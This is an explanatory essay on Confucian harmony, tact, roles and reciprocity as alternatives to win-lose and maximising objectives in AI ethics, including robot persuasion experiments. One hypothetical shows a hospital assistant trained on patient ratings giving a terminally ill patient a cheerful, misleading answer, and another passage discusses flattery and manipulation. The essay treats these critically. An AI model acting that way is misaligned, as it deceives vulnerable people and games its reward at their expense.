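# Harmony, reciprocity and balance as alternatives to win-lose objectives in AI ethics

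## What is a win-lose objective, and why look for an alternative outside Western ethics?

Some writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) want machines, and the companies and governments behind them, to pursue harmony, reciprocity and balance instead of winning. They draw on Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist, Hindu, African and Indigenous thought. They argue that engineers and policymakers have adopted, mostly without noticing, a picture of intelligence in which an agent competes with others or accumulates as much as it can of a single thing. In the early 2000s, philosophers were already asking for the ethics of technology to include a wider range of traditions, and in the 2020s this work has become a recognisable strand of AI ethics.

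The literature uses the phrase "win-lose" loosely. It may refer to the scoring of a chess program, to a system that always treats more as better, or to two countries racing to build the same technology. A remedy for one of these may do nothing for the others, so whether a proposal is any good depends on which one it objects to.

### Objectives, and sums that come to zero

An objective is what people build or train a system to bring about. In machine learning it is usually a number. Engineers write a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to raise the score. As *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out, the target a system works towards may differ from the one its makers specified. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that some gap is unavoidable, because training only approximates the formula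 and no formula fully captures what the developer meant. So anyone who replaces "win" with "harmonise" in a specification still has to show that the system has changed too.

A situation is zero-sum when one party's gain is exactly another party's loss, so gains and losses add up to zero. Chess is zero-sum, and so is dividing a cake between two people who like cake equally. A situation is positive-sum when all parties can gain together, as when two people each trade away something the other values more. A positive-sum situation may still end badly for one side or both.

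The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers separately, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences for possessing firearms. Any numbers in the right order can represent these outcomes. In the example below, the first number in each cell is the first prisoner's payoff, and a higher number is better.

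| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First confesses** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If the second confesses, the first gets 2 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is better for the first prisoner either way, and the same reasoning applies to the second. So both confess and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent.

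The prisoner's dilemma shows how self-interested players can miss a joint gain, so it is a mistake to use it, as people sometimes do, to illustrate win-lose competition. In a zero-sum game, whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the other's, so no outcome can be better for both players than another. In the dilemma, both prefer joint silence to joint confession. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, were looking specifically at games that are *not* zero-sum.

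Ordinary trade can have the same structure. The encyclopedia describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide separately whether to hand over their cap. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, swapping gives them 2 each and keeping gives them 1 each, but someone who keeps their cap and also receives the other's gets 3, while the giver gets nothing. Each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does. People may therefore fail to cooperate even when everyone could gain, so an argument for cooperation must do more than point out the possible gain.

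### Three complaints under one name

Some systems have win-lose objectives in the strict sense. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Each finished game scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. For a given position, a neural network estimated the final score and assigned a probability to each possible move. Training then moved the estimate towards the game's actual score, and the probabilities towards the moves that a search through possible continuations had favoured. The program started with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. After four hours of chess training it had overtaken Stockfish, a world-champion program, and it later played a 100-game match against Stockfish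 without losing a game.

This objective is zero-sum because one player's +1 is always the other's −1. That is the right choice for chess, since nobody wants a chess program to look for an outcome that is good for both sides.

Most current AI systems do not train on payoffs like these. That includes language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training them, describes the usual sequence. It begins with pretraining, in which a network reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective for this stage as

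$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Training first adjusts the network's internal settings, θ, to give as high a probability as possible to each token that came next, given the tokens before it. Developers then show the model examples of instructions with good responses. Next, they use preference tuning, which draws on people's choices between pairs of the model's own answers. Finally, the model practices on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests. None of these stages has an opponent. The preferred and rejected answers in preference tuning both come from the same model, and a rejected answer has no interests to harm.

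There are exceptions in research. To improve reasoning, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves, with the two players' rewards always adding to zero. One small model's average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, with no training on the benchmark subjects. The negotiation game is especially relevant to critics of win-lose design because real bargains often leave both sides better off, but the scoring here turned each bargain into a win, a loss or a draw. Liu and colleagues called self-play on games "largely unexplored" as a way of improving reasoning in language models, although *SPADE* (2026) lists an earlier attempt with an adversarial version of the word game Taboo. More recently, *GameSmith* (October 2026) scales up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games.

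The complaint about payoffs therefore applies only to game-playing programs and one line of research on language models, not to how developers train most of the systems people use. A company can still instruct an ordinary model to win a negotiation, but then the win-lose objective comes from the instruction rather than the training.

In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) objects more broadly that optimisation "assumes that more is always better". She argues that many values have a right amount that depends on the person and the occasion. Courage, for example, is a fitting response to real danger, so taking the most risks possible would not make someone the most courageous person. Her main analogy is German scientific forestry. To get the most wood, foresters planted timber trees at geometric intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Output rose, but over several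 generations the soil degraded, disease and storms did more damage, and the forests began to die. She adds that the account of value that optimisation assumes would be foreign to Confucian ethics, Ubuntu (an African family of ideas about persons in community) and Indigenous thought.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) surveys papers on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. In its sample, the vast majority of technical approaches used some form of utility maximisation. The survey uses "utility" in the economists' sense, as a number that represents what one chooser prefers. In ethics, utility maximisation means choosing the action that should produce the largest total of well-being, counting everyone. A system could maximise utility in the economists' sense while ignoring everybody except its owner.

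Maximising is not inherently zero-sum. A system that maximises the number of correct diagnoses, for example, takes nothing from anyone. Western thought also contains objections to maximising. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on post-growth economics, which rejects endless growth as a goal, and recommends "satisficing", which means meeting needs sufficiently within limits and then stopping. Schmer-Galunder's idea of a right amount comes from Aristotle. Even *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, uses the phrase "maximizing human flourishing" in its abstract.

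The critics' remaining complaint is that firms and states treat AI itself as a race that somebody must win. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work, before its rivals do. They point to the US government's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. They model the view as a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the table above: 3 each if neither side races, 4 and 0 if only one does, and 2 each if both do. They reject the view, arguing that racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, that the winner may not end up dominating anyone, and that racing provokes rivals to race. Even on the account that favours racing, the contest is not zero-sum, because both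 sides do better if neither races than if both do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the chance of disaster explicitly. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. A safe win is worth 1. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which would harm both states, and the loss may be larger than 1. The model is not zero-sum because a catastrophe is a loss to both states and a gain to neither. Their choices depend on how large they believe that loss to be, how far apart they are and how much the winner gains. Both race if they are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, and both pause if they fear it enough. In intermediate cases, either each would pause if it trusted the other to, or the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake. The paper calls the mutual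 pause "Safe Harmony", but the idea is not Confucian, since each state pauses to avoid its own losses.

People can also end up in a contest because they wrongly believe that one side must lose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites psychologists' work on zero-sum beliefs, the conviction that one party can gain only at others' expense, regardless of how resources are actually distributed. It instead describes AI rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures make the others less secure and prompt them to respond. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in January 2021 that some governments "mistakenly assume" that AI development is a zero-sum game. He offered "harmony without uniformity" as a basis for cooperation between countries whose values differ. Some people inside the industry are also uneasy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*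 (2026) refers to a July 2026 statement on pacing the frontier from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies.

Anyone who proposes harmony as a solution should say which of these complaints it addresses, because resolving one can leave another unresolved. A company could train a very considerate model and still rush it out three months early to beat a competitor. A treaty that ended the race between states would not change any training objective.

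### Four options and three rules

A small example shows how much depends on the objective. Two neighbouring farms draw water from one river. Each currently scores 4 on an agreed measure of how well it is doing. An AI system runs the pumps for the first farm and can choose among four plans, identified for now only by letter.

| Plan | First farm | Second farm | First farm's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
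| N | 7 | −3 | 10 | 4 |
| P | 10 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Q | 9 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

If the objective is the first farm's lead over its neighbour, the system picks N, but only because N hurts the neighbour so badly. This is a strange choice even from a selfish point of view, because the first farm gets 7 when it could have had 9 or 10. The two farms' combined total also falls from 8 to 4.

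If the objective is the first farm's own payoff, the system picks P. The neighbour's payoff drops from 4 to 2, not out of hostility but because the formula leaves it out. If the objective is the total payoff, which is utility maximisation in the ethical sense, the system picks Q, with 13. The neighbour stays at 4 and the first farm gets the whole gain of 5, because the total does not depend on who receives what. None of the three rules picks R.

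The river situation is not zero-sum, since the plans' totals in the last column range from 4 to 13. It becomes zero-sum under the first rule, which scores each farm by its lead over the other. Plan N then gives 10 and −10, plan P gives 8 and −8, and the two scores cancel under every other plan too. Whoever writes the objective can therefore turn a positive-sum situation into a win-lose contest by choosing what to measure. This is probably the most useful point left in the complaint about payoffs, though it is a narrow one.

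The three rules also require different information. To find the first farm's best plan, the system needs only the order of that farm's own payoffs. To compute a lead or a total, it must put both farms' payoffs on a common scale, so that a unit means the same for each. Critics who doubt that values can be put on one scale therefore have a stronger objection to N and Q than to P. Only one party makes a choice in this example, so it does not model a race, which needs at least two.

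### How non-Western traditions entered the discussion

In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (online April 2011, in print March 2012), Pak-Hang Wong observed that the new handbooks and companions on the ethics of technology showed an "absence and marginality" of non-Western philosophy. He set out to build a general Confucian account that people from outside the tradition could use. His notes mention earlier work, including a Confucian ethics of technology from 2002, a Daoist analysis from 2010, and a body of "intercultural information ethics" by Charles Ess, Rafael Capurro, Soraj Hongladarom and others. He thought the field had studies of single issues but lacked a systematic account.

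Confucianism, which began with the teaching of Confucius in ancient China, focuses on cultivating good character and living well in one's roles, such as parent, child or official. Its idea of harmony, in which things adjust to each other but remain different, has become the most commonly proposed alternative aim. Wong and Wang (2021) collected such work in *Harmonious Technology*, and their introduction defended what they called a multicultural turn in the ethics of technology.

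Writing on AI ethics has also drawn on Ubuntu and Daoism. Ubuntu is named after a Bantu word for humanity, and *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a proposal for African schools, gives its usual summary, "I am because we are." It credits Sabelo Mhlambi with recasting rationality as relationality and Thaddeus Metz with grounding Ubuntu in moral philosophy. Daoism, Confucianism's major Chinese rival, entered AI ethics through education. *Alternative AI Philosophy* (2026) values Daoism for questioning calculating reason and the separation between the knower and the known.

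*Dharma*, or righteous duty, and *ahimsa*, or non-harm, are central to Hindu ethics, and *ArGen* (2025) used such principles to steer a language model. Buddhism puts compassion (*karuṇā*) and equanimity near the centre. Quartz's *The case for uniting the East and West to build ethical AI* adds that the supreme happiness Buddhists seek differs from satisfying individual preferences because it is the same for everybody. "Indigenous ethics" covers many peoples, and any summary loses differences between them. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) names reciprocity, interdependence and respect for the continuity between human and ecological communities as frequent themes. Schmer-Galunder mentions the Haudenosaunee principle of weighing a decision's effects on the next seven generations.

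By 2026, at least some staff at the large AI laboratories were using the language of many cultures and many centres. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for AI that supports flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric" way. They argue that what makes a life good varies in part with culture.

The recurring reason to look outside Western ethics is that AI ethics principles have come mostly from North America and Western Europe. Jobin and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019) surveyed 84 documents. The United States produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, together more than a third, while Japan, the next single country, produced 4. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents. According to The Week's *Challenges in implementing 'normative' AI guidelines, say researchers* (2023), 34.5%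 of them came from North America, 31.5% from Western Europe and 11.5% from Asia, while South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 4.5%. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that the content is skewed too, because Kantian and other liberal ideas dominate the discussion and leave out the collective side of moral life.

The counts are solid evidence that few people outside North America and Western Europe helped write the documents, but much weaker evidence about the documents' objectives. Principles written in Nairobi or Seoul might well include the same privacy and fairness requirements as principles written in Brussels. The Quartz essay describes AI ethics as dominated by Western theories, yet it also reports that every tradition it looks at praises honesty, compassion and altruism. Wong looked beyond Western ethics for a different reason. Following the philosopher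 Joel Kupperman, he thought that attending only to Western traditions narrows what philosophers are able to think of. That reason would hold even if every region had written its fair share of the guidelines. It can be tested only one tradition at a time, by asking whether an idea such as harmony would lead a system to choose differently.

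## What does Confucian harmony mean, and what would it ask of a machine?

Confucian texts contrast harmony, *he* (和), with sameness, *tong* (同), and they treat the person who agrees with everything as an obstacle to harmony. In everyday English, however, harmony suggests that everyone agrees, or at least that nobody argues. A chatbot with harmony in this everyday sense as its objective would go along with whatever its user said.

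### Soup, zithers and the agreeable minister

The best-known explanation of harmony comes from the *Zuo Commentary*, an ancient chronicle that became one of the Confucian classics. The Duke of Qi remarks that only one of his ministers, Liangqiu Ju, is in harmony with him. His adviser Yan Ying replies that Ju is merely the same as him. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup. The cook combines water, vinegar, salt and plums with fish or meat, adds more of whatever is lacking and tones down whatever is too strong. A good minister treats the duke's judgements in the same way, pointing out the flaws in plans the duke approves, so that the plans improve, and the merits in plans he rejects. Ju approves what the duke approves and rejects what he rejects. Yan Ying says that no one would eat water seasoned with water, or listen to zithers that all play one note.

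Music also shows that harmony is a relationship between things. A G at 392 hertz sounds good with a C at 262 hertz because the ratio of their frequencies is very close to 3 to 2. Neither note is harmonious by itself. Confucian harmony likewise describes how people relate to one another, so nobody could measure it by examining each person separately and adding up the results, as a utilitarian does with well-being.

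In 2010 the philosopher Kam-por Yu described four features of Confucian harmony. First, it balances different things, as a cook balances flavours, and the right balance is rarely equal amounts. Second, it is not complete agreement. Third, it is not unprincipled compromise. If one engineer calculates that a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and another calculates 20, setting the limit at 15 is not harmony. Fourth, acceptance and rejection complete each other, as when Yan Ying's good minister keeps one part of a plan and argues against another.

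In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, Wong used a comparison with music to set three conditions for harmony. Each element must perform its own role, fit with the others and not overpower them. He added that a harmonious relationship must rest on reasons, so one party may persuade another but not simply prevail.

These conditions rule out some of what a selfish or win-lose objective allows. In the example of two farms that share a river, an AI system runs the pumps for the first farm. Plan N ruins the neighbour and plan P halves the neighbour's score, so both fail because one farm overpowers the other. Plan Q gives the first farm 9 and leaves the neighbour at 4, while plan R gives each farm 6, and both seem to pass. The three conditions don't specify how to divide a gain, so choosing between Q and R requires a more exact rule, such as the one Zhao Tingyang proposes.

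Harmony in this sense is also never finished. Chenyang Li's *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), the first book in English on the subject, contrasts it with a fixed order to which everything must conform, which Li finds in Pythagoras and Plato. *Li Zehou's "Harmony is Higher than Justice"* (D'Ambrosio, 2020) explains that Chenyang Li compares such an order to a pool of dead water. In his account, Confucian harmony needs difference and tension. The parties coordinate, the coordination changes them, and the change creates new tensions for them to work out. So a system that found a good arrangement and then held everybody to it would have stopped harmonising.

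In a 2016 review of the book, Jiyuan Yu found difference, tension and cooperation in Plato too, so the contrast with Greek thought may be smaller than Li suggests. He also pointed out that both traditions take harmony to mean that each party gets what it is due. The key question is then how to determine what each party is due, and Yu asked for a fuller Confucian answer. A system that allocates water or hospital beds would need such an answer, because the definition of harmony does not specify what each party should get.

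### Tact

In 2020 Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki proposed adding harmony to the core principles of AI ethics. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls had condensed the many published lists of principles into five: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just, and make systems explicable. Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki thought that principles for the whole world should include an idea so central to East Asia. They also thought the five principles neglected the practical questions of which tasks nobody should use a system for, when it should stay silent, and what it should not ask or record.

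They preferred "harmonizing AI" to "harmonious AI" because, like Chenyang Li, they cared more about the process than the final state. "Harmonizing AI" is deliberately ambiguous, covering both people's efforts to fit AI into society and AI that improves relations between people.

They propose tact as the means to harmony. Tact is the ability to perceive a particular situation and the people in it, and to act fittingly. They use the German word *Takt*, which also means the beat that keeps an orchestra together. The early nineteenth-century German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart applied the concept to teaching. A teacher with *Takt* can fit a general lesson plan to particular pupils, and can tell when to speak, when to let them speak, and when a pupil is ready for an important idea.

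Tact also requires acting on what one perceives. Someone who sees that a remark will hurt and makes it anyway is tactless. The philosopher David Heyd describes a guest who ignorantly drank from his finger bowl at Queen Victoria's table. She drank from hers too, saving him from embarrassment. No etiquette book would have recommended this, and on another evening it would have been bad manners. Because the same act can be tactful or tactless depending on the occasion, Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki doubted that simple rules would be enough for a machine. It would have to learn, adapt and follow people's cues.

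A tactful system would therefore have to recognise what kind of situation it is in and what is socially and morally at stake, estimate what the people present feel and understand, and predict how each thing it might say or do would affect them. The three authors expected much of the information needed to come from software that reads posture, facial expression and tone of voice. They wrote before chatbots had a mass audience, and they thought robots and avatars were better suited to tact than chatbots, which have no body to make contact with.

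Experiments with robots suggest that such a system could easily go wrong. In a 2015 study by Malte Jung and colleagues, a robot tried to repair the damage when team members attacked one another, which made the team more aware of the conflict. Iqbal and Riek found in 2017 that groups of people moved together less well when robots joined them. But Margaret Traeger and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a robot made vulnerable remarks, the people working with it talked more to each other. Robots can evidently change how people treat one another, but it is much less clear whether they can reliably change it for the better.

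All this sensing threatens privacy. Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki say that a woman who has had a miscarriage should not keep seeing advertisements for baby products. To stop them automatically, a system must work out that she has lost a pregnancy, which a tactful acquaintance would not pry into. They reply that tact includes restraint in collecting data, and borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's phrase "tactful inattention", as when a passer-by looks away from a neighbour undressing at a window. A camera that checks whether people are keeping their distance in a pandemic can detect faces without identifying anyone. Where a system lacks the information to be tactful, it should at least let the user tell it to stop.

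A stop button does not require the machine to infer what a person wants, so it is probably the better solution where one unwelcome message does little harm, but it comes too late if the first message does the damage.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. A model that predicts how words will make someone feel can help a salesman as well as a nurse. The philosopher Heisook Kim (2025), in *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, warns that AI systems already anticipate desires that people don't yet know they have, and nudge people accordingly. Wong's requirement of reasons offers a Confucian reply. A system that persuades someone by influencing their mood, without giving reasons they could examine, overpowers them even if the conversation stays pleasant. This test is sound in principle, but an outsider may find it hard to apply to a friendly transcript.

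The proposal fits closely with Japanese policy. In a 2016 plan, the Japanese government used the name Society 5.0 for a "human-centered society" that combines cyberspace with physical space to pursue economic growth and solve social problems together. It would follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies, and would put AI, sensors and robots into care, transport and public services. Machines would then be in constant contact with people, so how they behave around people would matter. Nishida had helped lead a state-funded research programme, begun in 2009, on information technology in harmony with people.

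The Japanese ideal of harmony, *wa*, came from the Confucian one but leans further towards consensus. Japan's constitution of 604 opens with an instruction to value harmony and avoid quarrels. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka broke *wa* down into simple phrases, including "we want to be one thing" and "we all want the same", which sound very much like *tong*. Konishi and colleagues (2009) interviewed Japanese nurses who often disagreed with doctors but kept quiet because of differences in rank. Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki cite this study as a warning against confusing harmony with conformity. Anyone who builds a machine for *wa* would have to decide whether it should help the nurse speak up or help the meeting go smoothly.

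### A bad diagnosis

The three authors give the example of a patient whose cancer treatment has failed. A machine-learning system might detect the failure accurately and be able to write the message. They argue that using it to break the news could still be tactless, because it matters who does so. A machine that imitated compassion might make things worse by seeming deceptive.

Suppose a patient opens her hospital's AI assistant late one evening and asks what her new scan means, and the scan shows that her cancer is terminal. The assistant could tell her at once, or it could say something vague and cheerful about the many treatments available. Or it could say that the result is serious and that her doctor should go through it with her, offer to get the doctor on call that evening, and ask how much she wants to know now. If she wanted to know everything, it would tell her the truth.

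Now suppose the hospital has trained the assistant to raise the average rating, out of 5, that patients give at the end of a conversation. The blunt answer might earn a 2, the careful one a 3 and the cheerful one a 4.5, so the assistant gives the cheerful answer. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the patient is more satisfied at the moment the hospital asks her.

A tactful system would choose the careful answer, which also fits Wong's three conditions. The doctor still breaks the news and answers for it, while the assistant recognises when the doctor is needed and fetches them. The patient decides how much to hear, so the assistant doesn't overpower her by concealing the result or by telling her more than she wants to know.

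If the hospital had asked the patient or her family six months later, the careful answer might have scored higher, so a better satisfaction score would sometimes favor the same answer as tact. But a family that never discovered the deception might give the cheerful answer full marks, while a Confucian would still call it an unprincipled compromise with the truth. The three conditions also leave other questions open, such as what the assistant should do if the patient's son asks it to keep the result from her, since her role as a patient and his as a son call for different responses.

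Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki argue that replacing the satisfaction score with a harmony score would not help either. They consider a machine that measures harmony for itself and maximises it undesirable and probably impossible. People experience harmony jointly, so the people involved should evaluate it together. This position is consistent, but it leaves engineers without a number to train on. Berberich and colleagues suggest systems that adapt to people and that people can correct directly, for instance by telling a recommender what they dislike instead of having it infer this from their clicks.

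The most obvious danger in tact is flattery, since an assistant that learns to spare people's feelings can easily slip into telling them what they want to hear. Berberich, Nishida and Suzuki concede that the biggest limitation of their principle may be its tendency to avoid conflict, and that tact should not prevail where human rights are at stake.

Confucian texts call the flatterer the "village worthy". Confucius calls him a thief of virtue, and Mencius, the most influential of his early followers, describes him as a man who pleases everybody and whom nobody can quite fault. D'Ambrosio connects this figure with Confucius's advice to look closely at anyone whom everybody hates or everybody likes. By that standard, near-perfect user ratings would be a reason to investigate a chatbot.

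The Confucian remedy is remonstrance, the duty to object when someone is about to do wrong. The *Classic of Filial Piety* requires it of a son towards his father and of a minister towards his ruler. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to machines. It argues that a morally competent robot must be willing to object, with a rebuke if necessary, when people propose to break shared norms, even if that is impolite. It draws on studies suggesting that a robot's response to wrongdoing can influence what people around it regard as acceptable.

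A machine can remonstrate tactfully if tact affects only how and when it objects. In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents. The patient's assistant may choose its moment and its words with care, but it must not alter the result of the scan.

### Robots with roles

Remonstrance belongs to a role, such as that of a son or a minister. *Confucian robot ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019) proposes an approach to robots based on roles, as an alternative to designs based on rules or on calculating the best consequences. In Confucian role ethics, people become good by living their roles well and reflecting on them. The traditional list has five relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend.

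Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes one practical argument for roles: a robot that follows rules in changing surroundings needs a vast number of exceptions, which it must search and revise as it works. A role narrows the problem. For example, a companion robot for one elderly woman knows her routine and owes her more than it owes other people, although it should still call an ambulance if it sees a stranger fall in the street.

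Judging by roles also leads to different verdicts on whole products. Zhu takes two examples from *Just Hierarchy* (2020), a book by Daniel Bell and Pei Wang. Society should support a machine that does chores so that adult children have more time to look after their parents, but restrict a cute robot that takes over the caring if the parents come to care more about the robot than about their children. The second machine could easily get a higher satisfaction score, since the parents are delighted with it.

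Bell and Wang apply reciprocity to self-driving cars. If owners can choose how readily their cars give way, a car that gives way will keep losing out to cars that do not, and its owner will learn to be less considerate. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest setting every car to give way by default, so that anyone who gives way can expect the same from others.

Ordinary chatbots have no such roles. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, observes that systems such as ChatGPT deal with users in a generic, anonymous way, and suggests training them to recognise the duties of a particular role. He also considers a Confucian objection to the idea of virtuous AI. The *Analects* says that a person of noble character "is not a vessel", meaning a mere instrument, and a program looks much like an instrument. Seok replies that the aim is a system that learns from its relationships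 rather than one with virtues written in as rules. He leaves open whether software could ever have the inner commitment that Confucians expect.

In some languages, even a machine without a role has to take some account of social position. Korean has an elaborate system of honorifics, as Heisook Kim points out, so an assistant that speaks it must adjust its speech to the person it addresses.

### Do people listen to a robot that appeals to roles?

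A robot could refuse to help a student cheat because cheating is wrong, or because a good classmate would not do it. Wen, Kim and colleagues use this example in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication* to distinguish appeals to rules from appeals to roles. They and their collaborators have compared the two in a series of experiments.

In one of them, reported in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Boyoung Kim, Wen and colleagues analysed the behaviour of 199 online workers in the United States. Each rolled a virtual die in private and reported the number. A report of 1 to 5 earned between 10 and 90 cents, and a 6 earned nothing. Nobody could check an individual's report, but if everyone were honest, about 17% would report each number. Before the roll, some participants watched a video in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, gave them advice.

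| Robot's advice | Participants | Reported a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 35% |
| Rule: cheating is morally wrong | 53 | 38% |
| Identity: cheating will make you a cheater | 48 | 48% |
| Role: a good member of the workers' community would not cheat the others | 47 | 43% |

In every group, at least twice as many people as expected claimed the top payment. None of the three kinds of advice had a statistically significant effect compared with no advice. Kim and colleagues saw tentative signs that the rule did better than the role, but the group without advice did at least as well as either. The design may also have made the groups harder to compare, because the robot had told all the participants that cheating would leave less money for the next person, which is close to an appeal to community.

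Results were more encouraging, though patchy, when the task was simply to work carefully. Wen and colleagues ran four online experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a total of 316 participants counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades. Between the passages, the robot thanked everyone and gave some of them a reminder. In the rule version, it said that they were obligated to provide good data if they accepted payment. In the role version, it said that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing good data. The team had expected the rule to work better in such a short encounter. Participants also answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to paid work, and its timing varied between experiments.

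The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the robot's message has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. A factor above 3 counts as evidence for an effect, and one below a third as evidence against. The role message improved accuracy in an experiment with 105 participants, who answered the questionnaire just after the message (Bayes factor 15.1). In another experiment, with 48 participants, it improved attitudes to careful work (Bayes factor 3.1). The other 14 comparisons were inconclusive or counted against any effect. Wen and colleagues suggested that the questionnaire had prompted people to reflect on their role, a kind of reflection that Confucian ethics treats as essential to moral growth. They acknowledged that some findings might be false positives.

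Wen, Kim and colleagues then tested the suggestion directly in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They gave 119 participants the same counting task and either the rule or the role message. Half of the participants then had to spend at least six minutes writing about what the robot had said. On average, those who wrote made 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, and the others made 0.2 fewer. The evidence that reflection had an effect was very strong (34.8), while the evidence on wording pointed to no difference between rule and role (0.19).

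That weakens the earlier result in favour of roles. Even the finding about reflection is uncertain, because the participants who did not write went straight on to the second passage, and a six-minute rest might have helped too.

The best evidence for appealing to roles comes from a laboratory study of donations, *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2023). Each of 61 students at a university in Virginia received nine tickets in a lottery for $50 gift cards, and a robot in the room encouraged them to donate some to a fund for students in difficulty. The median donation was 4 tickets when the robot spoke of a moral principle of helping people in need, and 7 when it spoke of the students' responsibilities as members of the university and as friends of other students.

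The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.048), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value. The role speech also called the students "Patriots", their university's nickname, so the result may reflect an appeal to group loyalty that isn't specifically Confucian. Every student heard one of the two speeches, so the study cannot show whether the role speech raised donations or the rule speech lowered them. The rule speech may have put people off, since among those who heard it, students who felt closer to their fellow students gave less.

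In three studies with 1,693 participants, many more than in the original research, Kim, Wen and colleagues again found no evidence that moral advice from a robot deterred cheating, whether the advice appealed to rules, identity or roles. Participants who credited the robot with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. The team attributed this to reactance, the urge to resist pressure. In another version of the die game, role-based advice from a human reduced cheating, but no advice from a robot did.

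The experiments give little reason to think that robots become more persuasive by talking about roles. They are weaker evidence about Confucian role ethics itself, because they measure people's reactions over a few minutes, while the theory concerns character that forms over years. They also didn't test whether a robot makes better decisions when it reasons from roles. Wen, Han and Williams took a step towards that in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* (2022), with what they describe as the first computational approach to put roles at the centre of a robot's moral reasoning. The first die game, the four original counting experiments and the donation study all took place in the United States, and Wen and colleagues think that people in East Asia might be more receptive.

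### When the role is the problem

Roles can also harm the people who occupy them. Zhu reports the philosopher Higgins's worry that strong demands to conform to roles may oppress sexual minorities and others who live their roles in unusual ways. Zhu adds the example of an app that lets partners track each other's location, which appeals to people who care about a partner's safety but is just as convenient for people who want to control a partner. Most of the five traditional relationships are unequal, so an assistant designed to help people fulfil them might well help a husband get his way. Some governments have also used the language of harmony to justify censorship.

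Bell and Wang reply that hierarchies can be just or unjust. They reject those based on noble birth, race, sex or religion, and defend those that serve a morally desirable purpose. Bell has also argued that role duties need more fundamental moral principles to keep them in check. Zhu illustrates this need with a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot's role as caregiver does not settle whether the patient's health or choice should come first.

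This reply protects people, but it weakens the claim that roles are an alternative to rules, because rules now decide which roles deserve support. Some advocates of the approach accept this. Wen and colleagues, for example, combine Confucian roles with rules.

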